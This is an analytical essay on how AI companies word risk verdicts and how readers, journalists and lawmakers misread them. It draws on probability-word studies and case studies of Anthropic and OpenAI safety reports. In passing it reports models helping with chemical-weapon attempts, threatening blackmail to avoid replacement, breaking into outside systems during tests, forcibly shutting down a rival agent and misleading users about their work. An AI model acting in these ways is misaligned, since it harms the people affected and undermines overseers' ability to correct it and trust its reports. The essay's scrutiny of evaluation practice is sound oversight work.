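Likelihood is the chance that something is true or will happen. US intelligence agencies use "confidence" to mean how good the basis for that judgement is. Someone who has tossed a coin ten thousand times can have high confidence that the chance of heads is 50%. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers confuse the two.

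Readers seem to have kept confusing confidence with likelihood. A 2019 research paper from the National Intelligence University, released in 2024, traces how US agencies began to use levels such as "high confidence" more often in the early 2000s without defining them, including in the 2002 estimate that wrongly described Iraqi weapons programmes. Congress responded in 2004 by requiring reviews of how intelligence reports express uncertainty. The 2007 version of ICD 203, the first, told analysts to give confidence levels but did not define them either, and agencies adopted different criteria. After senior readers complained, analysts were told to state confidence and likelihood in separate sentences, but agencies were still issuing new guidance in December 2018. The paper also notes that analysts seemed to default to "moderate" in most reports.

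One of its examples helps with reading AI safety verdicts. A writer can reasonably say that one country will "probably" invade another and that confidence in this judgement is moderate. Saying that the country will "almost certainly" invade, but with low confidence, makes no sense because poor evidence cannot justify near-certainty. The same reasoning applies to very low probabilities. A company that calls a catastrophic risk "very low" is implicitly claiming strong evidence, so if it later adds that its tests were limited, readers should question the "very low" itself.

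### How people read the IPCC's words

The IPCC's scale let psychologists compare what authors were supposed to mean with what readers understood. In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) recruited 223 people from a university community in Illinois, 60% of them students. Each person read 13 sentences based on the 2007 IPCC report, such as one that called a large, abrupt change in Atlantic Ocean circulation "very unlikely" this century. For each sentence, they gave their best estimate of the probability the authors had in mind, and the lowest and highest values that seemed consistent with the sentence.

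One of the four groups saw only the words. Another could click a button at any time to open the IPCC's table of definitions. The other two saw numerical ranges in the sentence, beside each phrase. One of these groups saw the IPCC's own ranges, and the other saw narrower ones.

When the text gave no numbers, readers' median interpretation of "very unlikely" was 33%, the same as for "unlikely", although the IPCC defines "very unlikely" as less than 10%. The median for "very likely" was 86%, slightly below the IPCC's minimum of 90%, but a quarter of readers put it below 70%.

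The table of definitions brought some improvement across all the terms, but it did not reliably change how readers understood the most extreme words. For "very unlikely", 51% of people who saw only the words gave a range entirely outside the IPCC's definition, as did 52% of those who could look up the definition.

Putting numbers inside the sentence worked better. The median estimate for "very unlikely" fell from 33% to 17%, and across the four main terms the share of best estimates outside the IPCC's definitions fell from 53% to 41%. When the text gave narrower ranges, readers did too, and more of their ranges fell within the IPCC's limits (39%, compared with 22%).

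But 17% is still well above 10%, even though these readers could see the limit. The wording of the sentences might explain part of the gap, since the researchers had to rewrite some to get enough negative phrases. One rewritten sentence called it "very unlikely" that heat waves and heavy rain would not continue to become more frequent, a double negative that is easy to misread. Each person's score for "very unlikely" was an average over three sentences, so someone who answered 5% twice and misread the third as 90% would average 33%. However, Budescu and colleagues found no systematic differences between sentences using the same phrase, so misreading probably doesn't explain the whole effect.

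Budescu and other colleagues found the same pattern in a much larger study, which collected almost 11,000 responses from 25 samples of people in 17 languages (Budescu 2016, *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports*). One group had the IPCC's sentences and its table of definitions, and the other always saw the numbers beside the words. In every sample, people read the phrases as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. According to FERN's news report on the study, *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language*, putting the numbers beside the words raised the overall share of people who read the phrases as the IPCC intended from 27% to 40%, so most people still read them differently.

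Readers tend to interpret risk words as closer to 50% than the author meant, which can make them more worried or less worried depending on how the claim is phrased. If an AI company calls it "very unlikely" that its model could help someone build a weapon, readers will probably come away more worried than the company intended. If it calls it "very likely" that a skilled attacker could get past the safeguards, they will probably come away less worried than they should be.

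These experiments tested members of the public on climate statements, and the size of the effect could differ for AI. Budescu and colleagues cite earlier research showing that people also interpret a probability word differently depending on how severe the event is. In their own data, people took "likely" to mean a higher probability when it described something loosely defined, such as "the most extreme hot nights", than when it described a specific rise in sea level. AI reports contain many loosely defined events, such as "meaningful help" with a weapon, so readers may disagree about what the event is as well as how unlikely it is.

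Interpretations of risk words also vary with the reader's language. In *Lost in translation?*, British readers' interpretations differed somewhat from the IPCC's definitions, while Chinese readers' interpretations differed much more and varied more from person to person. This is compatible with the larger study, which found misreadings in the same direction everywhere. Budescu reports that adding numbers also brought the interpretations of readers of different languages closer together, which is relevant to companies whose English reports reach the rest of the world through translated news stories.

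Evidence is mixed on whether readers' opinions influence how they interpret risk words. The Illinois experiment found no consistent link between interpretation and age, sex or attitudes to climate change. According to FERN, a researcher on the multinational study said that people do let their opinions colour their perceptions. If that is right, people who already fear AI and people who already trust it will interpret the same verdict differently.

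### Should the words or the readers change?

An author could define the words to fit how people already use them. Budescu and colleagues asked their survey participants what the phrases meant in daily life, and used the American answers to set new cut-off points. About 40% of the Australian and British participants' readings of the IPCC sentences fell within the new definitions, compared with 26% within the IPCC's.

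Part of that improvement comes from changing the definitions, because the readers' answers were the same as before. Their natural ranges for "very unlikely" and "very likely" were much wider than the IPCC's, so answers were more likely to fall within them. An author who adopted these ranges would be understood more often but would convey less precise information. A definition of "very unlikely" that ordinary readers already share would be too broad to help a company distinguish a 5% risk from a 0.1% risk.

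Verma, Howgego and Padma report that two IPCC authors disagreed about whether there was a problem. Shreekant Gupta, who coordinated a chapter on risk and uncertainty, thought the panel should consider the study carefully. N. H. Ravindranath, who helped draft a summary for policymakers, saw no reason for change because policymakers from 195 countries had attended its launch and none had raised a serious objection.

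Policymakers may well understand the phrases better than the public does, but a lack of complaints is weak evidence that they do. People who misread "serious possibility" had no reason to complain, and Kent discovered the misunderstanding only because one reader happened to ask him for the odds.

### What admitting uncertainty does to trust

A company might leave out a caveat because it fears that admitting uncertainty will make readers trust it less. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested whether this happens in five experiments with 5,780 people in total. The experiments covered uncertainty about present facts, such as how many people are unemployed, rather than about the future. They are therefore a reasonable comparison for a capability test, which estimates what a model can do now.

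In the first experiment, 1,122 people read a short text about UK unemployment, tigers in India or global warming. Some saw a single figure, such as 1,484,000 unemployed. Others saw the figure with a range, such as 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. A third group saw the figure with a statement that there was some uncertainty and "it could be somewhat higher or lower". On a seven-point scale, average trust in the number was 4.52 for the plain figure, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the verbal statement. The difference between the plain figure and the range was not statistically significant.

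Later experiments varied the wording and the topic, and one used a national UK sample. The researchers then pooled the results of the four online experiments. The table gives effects in standard deviations, where 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.5 moderate.

| Compared with giving no uncertainty | Numerical range | Verbal statement |
|---|---|---|
| How uncertain the number seemed | +0.43 | +0.88 |
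| Trust in the number | −0.15 | −0.55 |
| Trust in the source | −0.03 | −0.21 |

A numerical range made people see that a figure was uncertain. It reduced their trust in the figure only slightly and did not detectably reduce their trust in the people who produced it. Stating the uncertainty in words reduced both kinds of trust more.

However, the comparison was not quite fair to words. In the unemployment example, the range showed that the figure was probably right to within about 5%. "Somewhat higher or lower" gave no limit, so a sensible reader might have imagined a much larger error. Vagueness could explain much of the lost trust, rather than the use of words itself.

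Numerical formats also differed in their effect on trust. The third experiment presented a news story about unemployment in eight different ways. Reporting a fall of "116,000 (range between 17,000 and 215,000)" did not significantly reduce trust in the number, but writing "116,000 (±99,000)" or giving the range without the central figure did. The difference between these results may be partly chance, but it is a reason not to assume that every numerical format preserves trust.

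When the researchers added a very light caveat to a figure, such as "estimated" or "around", trust did not fall, but readers also didn't see the figure as any more uncertain. A company that writes "an estimated 56%" may think it has disclosed the uncertainty in its test, but most readers will not notice the caveat.

The width of the range also had little effect on how uncertain people thought the number was. In the second experiment, the researchers showed some people a range half as wide as the original and others a range twice as wide. People's judgements of the uncertainty did not differ significantly, although the result came close to the usual cut-off. Van der Bles and colleagues suggest that readers could not tell whether a range was large without something to compare it with. METR gave an interval of 5 to 40 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, and readers who have never seen another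 model's interval may likewise not realise how wide that is.

In the last experiment, run with BBC News in October 2019, visitors to the BBC's website saw one of three versions of a real article on the UK labour market. The unemployment rate had risen to "3.9%", "an estimated 3.9%" or "an estimated 3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)". Among the 1,531 readers who answered a short survey, those who saw the range considered the figure slightly more uncertain, but they did not trust the figure or the statisticians behind it any less. The effect on perceived uncertainty was only 0.19 standard deviations, less than half the effect in the online experiments, perhaps because people read a real news story less attentively than a test passage.

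These results should somewhat reassure companies that are reluctant to publish uncertainty ranges, but the sources in the experiments were official statisticians, who had no product to sell. An AI company may seem more honest for admitting uncertainty about its own model, or the admission may confirm a suspicion that it is releasing something it does not understand. In the experiment about immigration, people with negative attitudes to immigration trusted the figures less overall, but caveats affected them in much the same way as everyone else. If the same is true for AI, sceptical readers will start with less trust but won't react more strongly to a caveat.

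A caveat can preserve readers' trust without informing them accurately. If a test result is unreliable, readers should trust it less after reading the caveat, so a caveat that leaves their trust unchanged may have failed. Van der Bles and colleagues measured whether trust fell, but not whether it matched the strength of the evidence.

### From "very low but not negligible" to "chemical weapon development"

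The public usually learns of a published verdict through journalists, who choose what to put first. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* of February 2026 shows how much the message can change in the coverage. The report assessed whether Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's most capable model, might autonomously tamper with the systems or decisions of an organisation using it, in a way that could later contribute to a catastrophe. Anthropic concluded that the overall risk was "very low but not negligible".

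The report also reproduced a long list of findings from the model's system card. One came from new tests in which the model operated a computer by clicking and typing in its graphical interface. Both Opus 4.6 and the model before it were more susceptible to misuse in these tests, and Anthropic had seen cases of a model knowingly helping, "in small ways", with attempts to develop chemical weapons or commit other serious crimes.

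The Indian news outlet NDTV covered the report under the headline *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception*. The finding appears four times on the page, in different forms:

| Part of the page | Wording of the finding |
|---|---|
| Headline | "Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development" |
| AI-generated summary | "The AI assisted in chemical weapon development" |
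| Opening paragraph | "the AI assisted in developing chemical weapons" |
| Second paragraph | Anthropic's sentence, including "in small ways" |

The caveat does not appear until the second paragraph, so someone who reads only the headline and summary could easily conclude that the model had helped to make an actual weapon. The summary also mentions unauthorised emails but leaves out that they occurred "in some rare instances", which the article says further down. The article gives Anthropic's overall verdict only in its seventh paragraph.

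The AI summary was only partly to blame for this. The opening paragraph had already dropped "in small ways", so the AI may have just shortened what the journalist wrote, and NDTV labels the summary as reviewed by its newsroom. There was also a good case for leading with the finding, because a model that knowingly helps with chemical weapons at all is news, and Anthropic had placed the sentence fifth in a list of more than a dozen points. An accurate headline could have been nearly as alarming, for example "AI model gave minor help towards chemical weapons in tests".

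The headline and the verdict are about different dangers, so putting them side by side would not have corrected the headline. Anthropic limited its report to harm caused mainly by the model's own actions and excluded deliberate misuse by people, such as using the model to help make a chemical weapon. The verdict of "very low but not negligible" therefore did not cover that risk. NDTV did not explain this limit, so readers who reached the seventh paragraph could make the opposite mistake and think that Anthropic had assessed the risk from chemical weapons and found it very low.

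The article was also more reassuring than Anthropic about the model's tendency to pursue its objective by any means possible. It said that prompting could correct this tendency. Anthropic had written that prompting reduced some of this overeager behaviour when the model was writing code, but did not help when the model was operating a computer through its graphical interface. The model had assisted with chemical weapons in that same setting.

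NDTV's article on the Opus 4.6 report shows that a short news story can drop both caveats that would raise readers' concern and caveats that would lower it, though one article cannot show how the press in general covered the report. The article ended with an episode from the previous year, in which an earlier Anthropic model threatened to expose a fictional engineer's affair to avoid being replaced. The episode was real, and NDTV described it as a test scenario, but it was not evidence about Opus 4.6 and may have strengthened the impression that the new report was about a model out of control.

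Expert readers read the report quite differently. METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted version and agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible", but it found several supporting claims weak without more analysis and thought the model's awareness of being tested might have distorted the results. METR had also noticed some minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment missed, which suggested there could be more.

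METR's confidence came partly from the weeks of public use without major incidents after the model's release. Anthropic had very little of that evidence when it published the report on 11 February, so the verdict had weaker support then than when METR endorsed it.

Readers also can't easily tell how closely METR and Anthropic agreed, because Anthropic's overview and METR's executive summary both give the verdict without a number. If one had in mind a risk of 0.1% and the other 3%, both could still have called it "very low but not negligible", much as Kent's colleagues all accepted "serious possibility".

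## How does pressure inside a company change what its report says?

In February 2026, Anthropic had to judge whether its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, could do the work of a junior AI researcher. The model passed most of the automated tests for this, so the company relied mainly on a survey of sixteen of its own staff. Five of them originally answered that the model could already do the job or probably would within three months, but the company reported that none of the sixteen believed it had reached the threshold.

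METR later examined the survey and how Anthropic used it, so outsiders can trace this verdict from the first answers to the published sentence. Most other accounts of pressure inside AI companies are much less detailed, and some are only allegations.

### How five answers disappeared

The threshold is the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote researcher at Anthropic. Anthropic watches for it because a model that could do AI research might speed up AI progress until the company's safety methods could not keep up. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 shows that the automated tests could no longer contribute much. In one test, a model has to make code run faster. Opus 4.6 achieved a 427-fold speed-up with an experimental scaffold, exceeding the 300-fold mark that Anthropic equated with 40 hours of expert work.

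For the survey, Anthropic deliberately included people who weren't among the heaviest users of its models, such as those in infrastructure and maintenance. Heavy users may have work that is unusually easy to automate, which would make the model look more capable than it is. But Anthropic acknowledged that people without much experience of a model can't easily have an informed opinion about it.

The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher after three months of improvements to its scaffolding and tools. Eleven people said this was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two said it was already possible. Anthropic then contacted the five who had said it was likely or already possible, because several of them had given inconsistent answers, which was a sensible reason. For example, some thought the model was unlikely to manage week-long tasks even with human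 help, which is hard to reconcile with it replacing a researcher. According to Anthropic, all five had either been judging an easier or different threshold, or rated the model's abilities lower on reflection.

| Stage | Result or wording |
|---|---|
| Original answers | 11 "unlikely", 3 "likely", 2 "already possible" |
| After the messages | 15 put the chance below 50%, and one never answered the question directly |
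| System card | "0 of 16 participants" believed the model could become a replacement within three months |
| Risk report | "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined" |

The "0 of 16" figure counts one person who never answered the question directly as a no. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different", which may well be true, but that still isn't a no to this question. METR called this a miscounted response and treated it as a significant issue in its original review. It removed the point from an updated version because it expected Anthropic to correct the risk report.

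Anthropic did publish the original answers, but they are on page 186 of the system card, while the conclusion that none of the sixteen believed the model could do the job is on page 14. Anthropic also writes on page 14 that "some survey respondents" thought Opus 4.6 could already do it with sufficiently powerful scaffolding. The two statements are compatible if that scaffolding is more than three months away, but a reader would have to work this out. Anthropic also described its case for ruling out the threshold as "more tenuous than for any previous model", and a reader who saw only "0 of 16" would miss that caveat.

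### What METR found wrong with the survey

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) identifies a basic problem with the answer options. The lowest was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so someone who thought the chance was 1% and someone who thought it was 45% would both have chosen it. If all sixteen respondents had put the chance at 40%, Anthropic could still have truthfully reported that none of them believed the model would reach the threshold.

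If there is a 40% chance that a model can replace a researcher, the chance of catastrophe is lower, because much more would have to go wrong. But Anthropic's argument that the catastrophic risk was very low relied mainly on the model lacking this ability. The survey could not distinguish 1% from 45%, so it was a poor basis for that argument.

METR also doubted that the respondents could estimate such chances accurately. Its controlled trials of how AI affects programmers' productivity had made it sceptical of what people report about AI's effect on their own work. It was especially sceptical that the respondents could judge how much more a model could do with better tools when they had not used that model much. Sixteen people is also a small sample.

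The survey's wording leaned towards a reassuring answer. It was titled "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey", where ASL-4 is the next level on Anthropic's scale of safeguards, and a statement in bold at the top told staff that the survey was one of the main inputs for "ruling out or in" that level. Respondents knew what their answers might trigger. This seems fairly harmless, since the statement mentioned both outcomes and METR did not think it inappropriate to give the survey's purpose. The label on the table containing the key question is harder to defend, because it referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months", so respondents could see which answer their employer expected.

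Following up only the five people whose answers implied more risk could also distort the result, even if nobody felt any pressure, because it can only lower the number of such answers. Suppose that four of the sixteen really think the model could do the job. One of them misreads the question and answers no, and two of the other twelve misread it and answer yes, so the survey records five yeses. Following up with those five corrects the two mistaken yeses, but nobody contacts the person who mistakenly answered no, so the final count is three instead of four. Anthropic could also have looked for contradictions among the other eleven, such as someone who reported an enormous boost to their own productivity but thought replacement unlikely.

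Anthropic also left out the word "modest" when it described the survey result in the risk report. The survey had asked staff about "modest" improvements to scaffolding, so the omission made their answers sound as if they covered larger improvements too.

Even a perfect survey would have left a gap in Anthropic's argument. METR pointed out that a model could speed up AI progress enormously without fully automating the work, if it did all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people still chose the direction of research. The threshold is supposed to identify models that pose this danger.

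### How much of this was pressure?

METR thought employees might feel more pressure to give low-risk answers in a conversation than in a survey. It saw only summaries of the follow-ups, but had no reason to expect that they put strong pressure on anyone. It rated the selective follow-up and the leading wording as minor issues, and the broad lowest answer option and the doubts about staff estimates as significant ones. Both significant issues would have weakened the survey even if respondents had felt no pressure.

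Anthropic also had less to gain from a "no" than it might seem. If the model had crossed the threshold, Anthropic's policy would have required a level of security that the model already had and a written case that the risks from any misaligned goals were acceptably low. Anthropic had already promised to write that case for Opus 4.6, and published it within days of the release. The company still had a stake in the answer, because announcing that a model could replace its researchers would have attracted a great deal of attention.

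The published sentence overstated the survey's findings, although the conclusion it supported was probably right, since METR accepted it on outside evidence. It would have been more accurate to say that eleven of sixteen staff thought replacement unlikely, and that four of the other five came to agree after the company asked them about it. That wording would give most readers noticeably less confidence than "none of the participants".

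### Testing against the clock

Anthropic disclosed in the Opus 4.6 system card that its staff used the model extensively to debug the software that tested it, analyse the results and fix problems "under time pressure". A model with hidden aims could in principle use that access to influence its own results. Anthropic also warned that teams working to tight schedules may accept code changes they do not fully understand.

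Anthropic considered the risk from Opus 4.6 small because its training methods were unlikely to produce a model with dangerous hidden aims, and its tests had found no evidence of any. *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, a critique of the system card, calls this circular because the model had helped look for such aims. The criticism is partly right, since much of the evidence came from Anthropic's own tests, though some came from outside organisations, including the UK's AI Security Institute.

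The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had only a week to examine what Opus 4.6 could do in biology. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, thezvi thought that Anthropic was right to release the model but that its process for making such judgements was "breaking down". He also complained that outside testers get only days, while Anthropic releases models every month or two. This shows that testing was short, but not that Anthropic cut it short to meet a release date. An outsider would need the original test plan, or the word of someone who saw it change, to establish that.

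A company's summary of its results can also leave out differences in the time allowed. In one trial, experts with doctorates used a model to work out how to reconstruct a difficult virus. Those with Opus 4.6 had three days, while an earlier group with Opus 4.5 had four. The Opus 4.6 group scored 0.52 on average and the Opus 4.5 group 0.61, and the Opus 4.6 group's protocols contained more critical failures. Anthropic noted beside the results that the different time limits might explain some of this. In its conclusions at the front of the system card, it did not mention the time limits and reported only that Opus 4.6 was "slightly less helpful" than Opus 4.5, just before judging that the model fell short of the next threshold for biological weapons. Nothing suggests that a deadline caused the shorter time limit.

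### Testing until the model passes

Companies test a model repeatedly during training, using saved copies called snapshots. Anthropic ran its dangerous-capability tests on several snapshots of Opus 4.6 and used the highest score any of them achieved. For this kind of test, testing more snapshots makes the verdict more cautious, because each one is another chance to find a dangerous ability.

The effect can reverse in tests of whether a model behaves well. The company wants the model to pass these tests, and a failure gives it a reason to train the model further and test it again. If it repeats this until a snapshot passes and releases that snapshot, the released model is certain to have passed, so readers may learn little about the model from the pass.

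Suppose a sound model passes a set of behaviour tests 95% of the time and a model with a serious hidden flaw passes 20% of the time. If a company tests one model once, a sound model is almost five times as likely to pass as a flawed one, so a pass is useful evidence. Now suppose the company tests up to ten snapshots and releases the first that passes. At least one will pass 89% of the time if they are all flawed, and almost always if they are all sound. A pass is then only about 1.1 times as likely with sound snapshots as with flawed ones, so it is almost no evidence that the released model is sound. The company could still truthfully report that the model had passed every test.

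This calculation assumes that the results are independent and that further training does not remove the flaw. A later pass is much stronger evidence than the calculation suggests if the training fixes the problem, and even weaker evidence if the training only teaches the model to behave well on those particular tests. A reader would need to know how many snapshots the company tested and what it changed after each failure.

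Critics raised this objection to Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 in 2025. Members of the team that assessed the model's behaviour replied that they had kept devising new tests instead of working through a fixed list, and that they had not trained the model very hard against the results. When they had used one test heavily in training, they said, they gave more weight to others. They also argued that the early snapshots were informative in themselves, since a model hiding bad aims would probably have slipped up at some stage of its development.

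These are good replies, but they don't remove the problem. The team conceded that it had not set any tests aside until the end, and that inventing new tests only delays the problem, because a company will still stop once its best testers can no longer find bad behaviour. One team member said that in practice they continued until they were reasonably confident that no remaining problem was severe enough to justify delaying the launch. That is a reasonable way to run a project, but it means that the more a company would lose from a delay, the more serious a problem has to be to stop a release.

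The team's strongest defence was that it had never meant the assessment to prove that Opus 4 was safe. The case for release was that the model was not capable enough to cause a catastrophe even if it tried. This was a fair answer in 2025, but it becomes less useful as models improve. By the time of Opus 4.6, Anthropic could no longer confidently rule out that the model had crossed some of its capability thresholds, so the case for release depended more on tests of behaviour.

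### The account of a man who wrote the reports

In October 2026, David Robinson resigned from OpenAI, where he had led the writing of the safety reports published with each major launch. He explained why in an essay for *The Atlantic*. Mint quotes him as saying that, "as the company sprints from one launch to the next", it fails to take the care he thinks necessary. He blamed a culture of "unimpeded optimism" about solving problems as they arise.

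thezvi quotes a longer extract in which Robinson wrote that he had overseen reports on 12 frontier model launches and led the drafting of OpenAI's current Preparedness Framework, the policy that defines High and Critical. He also wrote that, as far as he knew, he had never met a colleague there who had experience making aircraft fly safely or running nuclear reactors without a meltdown.

OpenAI answered that it was working with more external evaluators and improving its real-time monitoring to catch bad behaviour earlier in training. It also said it paused training or held models back when it needed to slow down. These measures could make its models safer, but they do not address whether the people writing the reports have enough time. Joshua Achiam, who works at OpenAI, called the core of Robinson's critique "substantial and correct" and described him as a sober colleague who had not arrived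 with fixed opinions about AI catastrophe. Achiam had no obvious reason to agree with a public attack on his employer, so his support makes the account more credible.

Mint and thezvi quote criticisms of OpenAI's pace, expertise and culture, but no accusation that anyone there rewrote a conclusion or left out a result. Robinson's experience makes it more plausible that haste weakens the evidence behind a report, because a rushed company will run fewer tests and have less time to investigate odd results. That experience is much weaker evidence that OpenAI's reports misrepresent the tests it does run.

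Some evidence suggests that OpenAI's reports remained frank. thezvi, who identifies Robinson as the lead writer of the GPT-6 Astra system card, describes it as "screaming that things are horribly wrong". If that is a fair reading, pressure did not stop Robinson's team from publishing alarming findings. The problem may instead have been that OpenAI launched the model anyway, which better wording would not have fixed.

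### A letter to Congress

The clearest example of a company softening its account comes from a letter that 22 members of Congress wrote on 10 August 2026. In July, Anthropic had disclosed that Claude models broke into the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the test environment was connected to the internet. Straight Arrow News' *Frontier AI models escaped testing safeguards as Trump weighs regulations* reports that the company blamed a misunderstanding with Irregular, which helps test its models. Reuters' *US House Democrats seek answers from OpenAI, Anthropic over rogue AI agents* reports that the letter asked what Anthropic had done since to prevent such incidents.

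In its reply, Anthropic described the incidents as "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned goals". Nathan Calvin, an AI safety campaigner, later quoted this sentence in a list of criticisms of the company that thezvi reproduced. Anthropic's public post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), dated 31 August, instead attributed the incidents to a security failure and to two problems with the models themselves: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task.

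The misconfiguration explains how the models reached the internet, but not why, as Straight Arrow News reports, some older Claude models continued their attacks after realising that something was wrong. The Business Times' *Anthropic discloses fourth AI hacking incident missed in earlier review* describes Anthropic's later finding that Claude had discounted or misread evidence that it was on the live internet. The letter can be defended as literally true, because a model that recklessly pursues its assigned task does not necessarily have misaligned goals of its own. But a member of Congress who read only the letter could reasonably have concluded that fixing the test environment would solve the problem.

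Anthropic also assured the lawmakers that the safeguards on its released models would have prevented the behaviour. Representative Greg Casar, one of the lawmakers who had written to the company, objected in a follow-up letter that nobody outside Anthropic could check this while the company withheld the logs (Casar, 2026). He added that it had given very little information about the results of its follow-up experiments.

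Calvin wrote that Anthropic later walked the letter back. A senior Anthropic researcher reportedly called the letter's account a mistake that did not reflect the company's best understanding of what had happened. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied to Calvin and accepted that some items on Calvin's list were mistakes. According to thezvi's summary, Amodei agreed that the letter, among other items, could have been handled better.

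It is well established that Anthropic gave Congress a more reassuring explanation than it gave the public, but the reason is unclear. The company may have wanted to avoid regulation, or the people who wrote the letter may not have known what its researchers had concluded. The evidence fits both possibilities. Either way, the lawmakers who could regulate Anthropic received the less informative explanation.

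Anthropic's original disclosure was also incomplete, though this looks like an honest oversight. The company had reviewed 141,006 test sessions before announcing the three incidents. In September it reported that the review had missed some sessions, which contained a fourth break-in, by an early version of Opus 4.6.

### Do companies exaggerate danger to advertise power?

Some critics think companies are instead under pressure to play up danger, because calling a model dangerous advertises its power to customers and investors. Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher, made this charge about OpenAI's announcement that its models had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a test. He told Straight Arrow News that it was "very obviously a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second". He added on LinkedIn that if he had committed felony hacking, lawyers rather than marketers would have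 written his press release.

An announcement can promote a company and still be accurate, so checking whether the dangerous abilities are real is a better test than judging its tone. Anthropic at first withheld its Mythos model from general release because of its hacking skills, and outside results suggest that those skills were real. IBTimes UK's *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims* reports that Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in its Firefox browser while testing the model, and that Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them rated high or critical.

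A single figure can still give an exaggerated impression. In one of Anthropic's tests, Mythos turned flaws in Firefox into fully working attacks 72% of the time, compared with about 1% for Opus 4.6. The test version of the browser lacked some critical defences, and nearly all the successes relied on two particular flaws that have since been fixed. When Anthropic removed those two flaws, the success rate fell to 4.4%. Anthropic published both numbers, but commentators repeated the 72%. Mythos was a real advance, but anyone who heard only the 72% figure would have greatly overestimated how easily it could attack an up-to-date browser.

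Another test is whether a company accepts commercial losses to act on its warnings. Amodei told Calvin that Anthropic had Mythos-class models in February 2026 but did not make them generally available until June, and that this probably gave up a significant part of its lead over competitors. He also said that its safeguards against biological misuse block so much legitimate research that biologists joke about them and rivals use them as a selling point. A company interested only in looking powerful would have little reason to annoy paying customers like this.

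These are Amodei's own estimates of what the decisions cost, and restricting access to Mythos may also have made it more desirable. IBTimes UK reports that about 200 organisations were in the restricted programme by late May, and that the model cost $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens (a token is a short piece of text). thezvi accepts that the decisions on Amodei's list had a substantial cost, but thinks other considerations forced Anthropic to make several of them. The delay is therefore reasonable evidence that Anthropic believed its warning, though it doesn't rule out publicity as another motive.

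The charge that companies publicise danger mainly as advertising is harder to square with what they withhold or play down, because an advertiser should be eager to publicise every alarming incident. The Business Times reports that OpenAI's agents hijacked a German-language wiki and several other sites, and that OpenAI chose not to disclose this until Reuters made it public. Anthropic likewise played down what the break-ins revealed about its models in its letter to Congress. The admission that staff had tested Opus 4.6 in a hurry, with the model's own help, made Anthropic look careless rather than impressive.

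Some of the most dramatic claims also come from outside the companies. In June 2026, a claim spread online that Mythos had breached classified systems at the US National Security Agency. IBTimes UK traces it to Senator Mark Warner, who was repeating what a general had told him about an authorised test on government networks. As the quotation spread, people left out that the government had arranged the test. Warner had told the story to argue for faster testing of new models before their release.

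## Does the same risk label mean the same thing from one model to the next?

Anthropic called the risk of a catastrophe caused by misaligned behaviour in its models "very low" in July 2026 and "low" in August. OpenAI's labels moved further, from "on the cusp" of High for biology in April 2025 to Critical for cybersecurity in September 2026. These changes may mean that the models became more dangerous, but a company can also change a label because it has redefined the threshold or now demands a different amount of proof. The risk can also grow while the label stays the same.

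### Four times "very low"

| Date | Model | Anthropic's label for misalignment risk |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | "very low, but not fully negligible" |
| February 2026 | Opus 4.6 | "very low but not negligible" |
| Spring 2026 | Mythos Preview | "very low, but higher than for previous models" |
| July 2026 | Opus 5 | "very low" |
| August 2026 | Mythos 5 and Model 2, an unreleased internal model | "low" |
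| September 2026 | Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 | "low" |
| November 2026 | Mythos 5.2 | "low" |

The Opus 4 report, by Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic, was a trial run. METR summarised the label as meaning that the models "do not pose a significant risk" of actions that contribute "significantly" to a later catastrophe, which defines one vague word with another. Anthropic (2025) also noted that the report was not "load-bearing", because Opus 4 had not crossed the threshold at which the company's policy would have required such an argument. By February, Anthropic had promised to make the argument for Opus 4.6, so nearly the same label helped to fulfil a commitment and described a more capable model.

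Anthropic said the risk had risen with Mythos Preview, but it kept the same label. Suppose, for illustration, that "very low" covers any chance of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%. The risk could rise ninefold, from 0.1% to 0.9%, without changing the label, while a much smaller rise, from 0.9% to 1.1%, would change it. Readers who watched only for a change of label would miss the larger rise. Anthropic added that it would have to make faster progress on safeguards to "keep risks low".

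### Why "very low" became "low"

In its September system card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic attributed the August change to "increased uncertainty in light of recent incident disclosures". The incidents were break-ins at outside organisations during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic disclosed them at the end of July, after it had released Opus 5, so it had a specific new reason to revise its label within weeks.

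Greater uncertainty can justify a worse label even if the company's best guess hasn't changed. Suppose Anthropic had thought there was a 90% chance that the risk of catastrophe was 0.1%, and a 10% chance that it had misunderstood its models and the risk was 5%. The weighted average would be 0.59%. If the incidents raised the chance of a misunderstanding to 30%, the average would rise to about 1.6%, although the best guess would still be 0.1%.

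The Japanese outlet ITmedia, in *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ*, instead presents the models' behaviour in tests as the basis for the higher risk rating. In one experiment, several Claude agents shared a workspace and competed for resources, and Mythos 5 forcibly shut down a rival agent. Mythos 5 also misled users about the quality of its work. ITmedia mentions the cybersecurity results as a further influence. The two explanations are compatible, since bad behaviour is a good reason to become less certain about a model. But ITmedia's article suggests that Anthropic found its models to be worse, while the system card suggests that Anthropic found it knew less than it thought.

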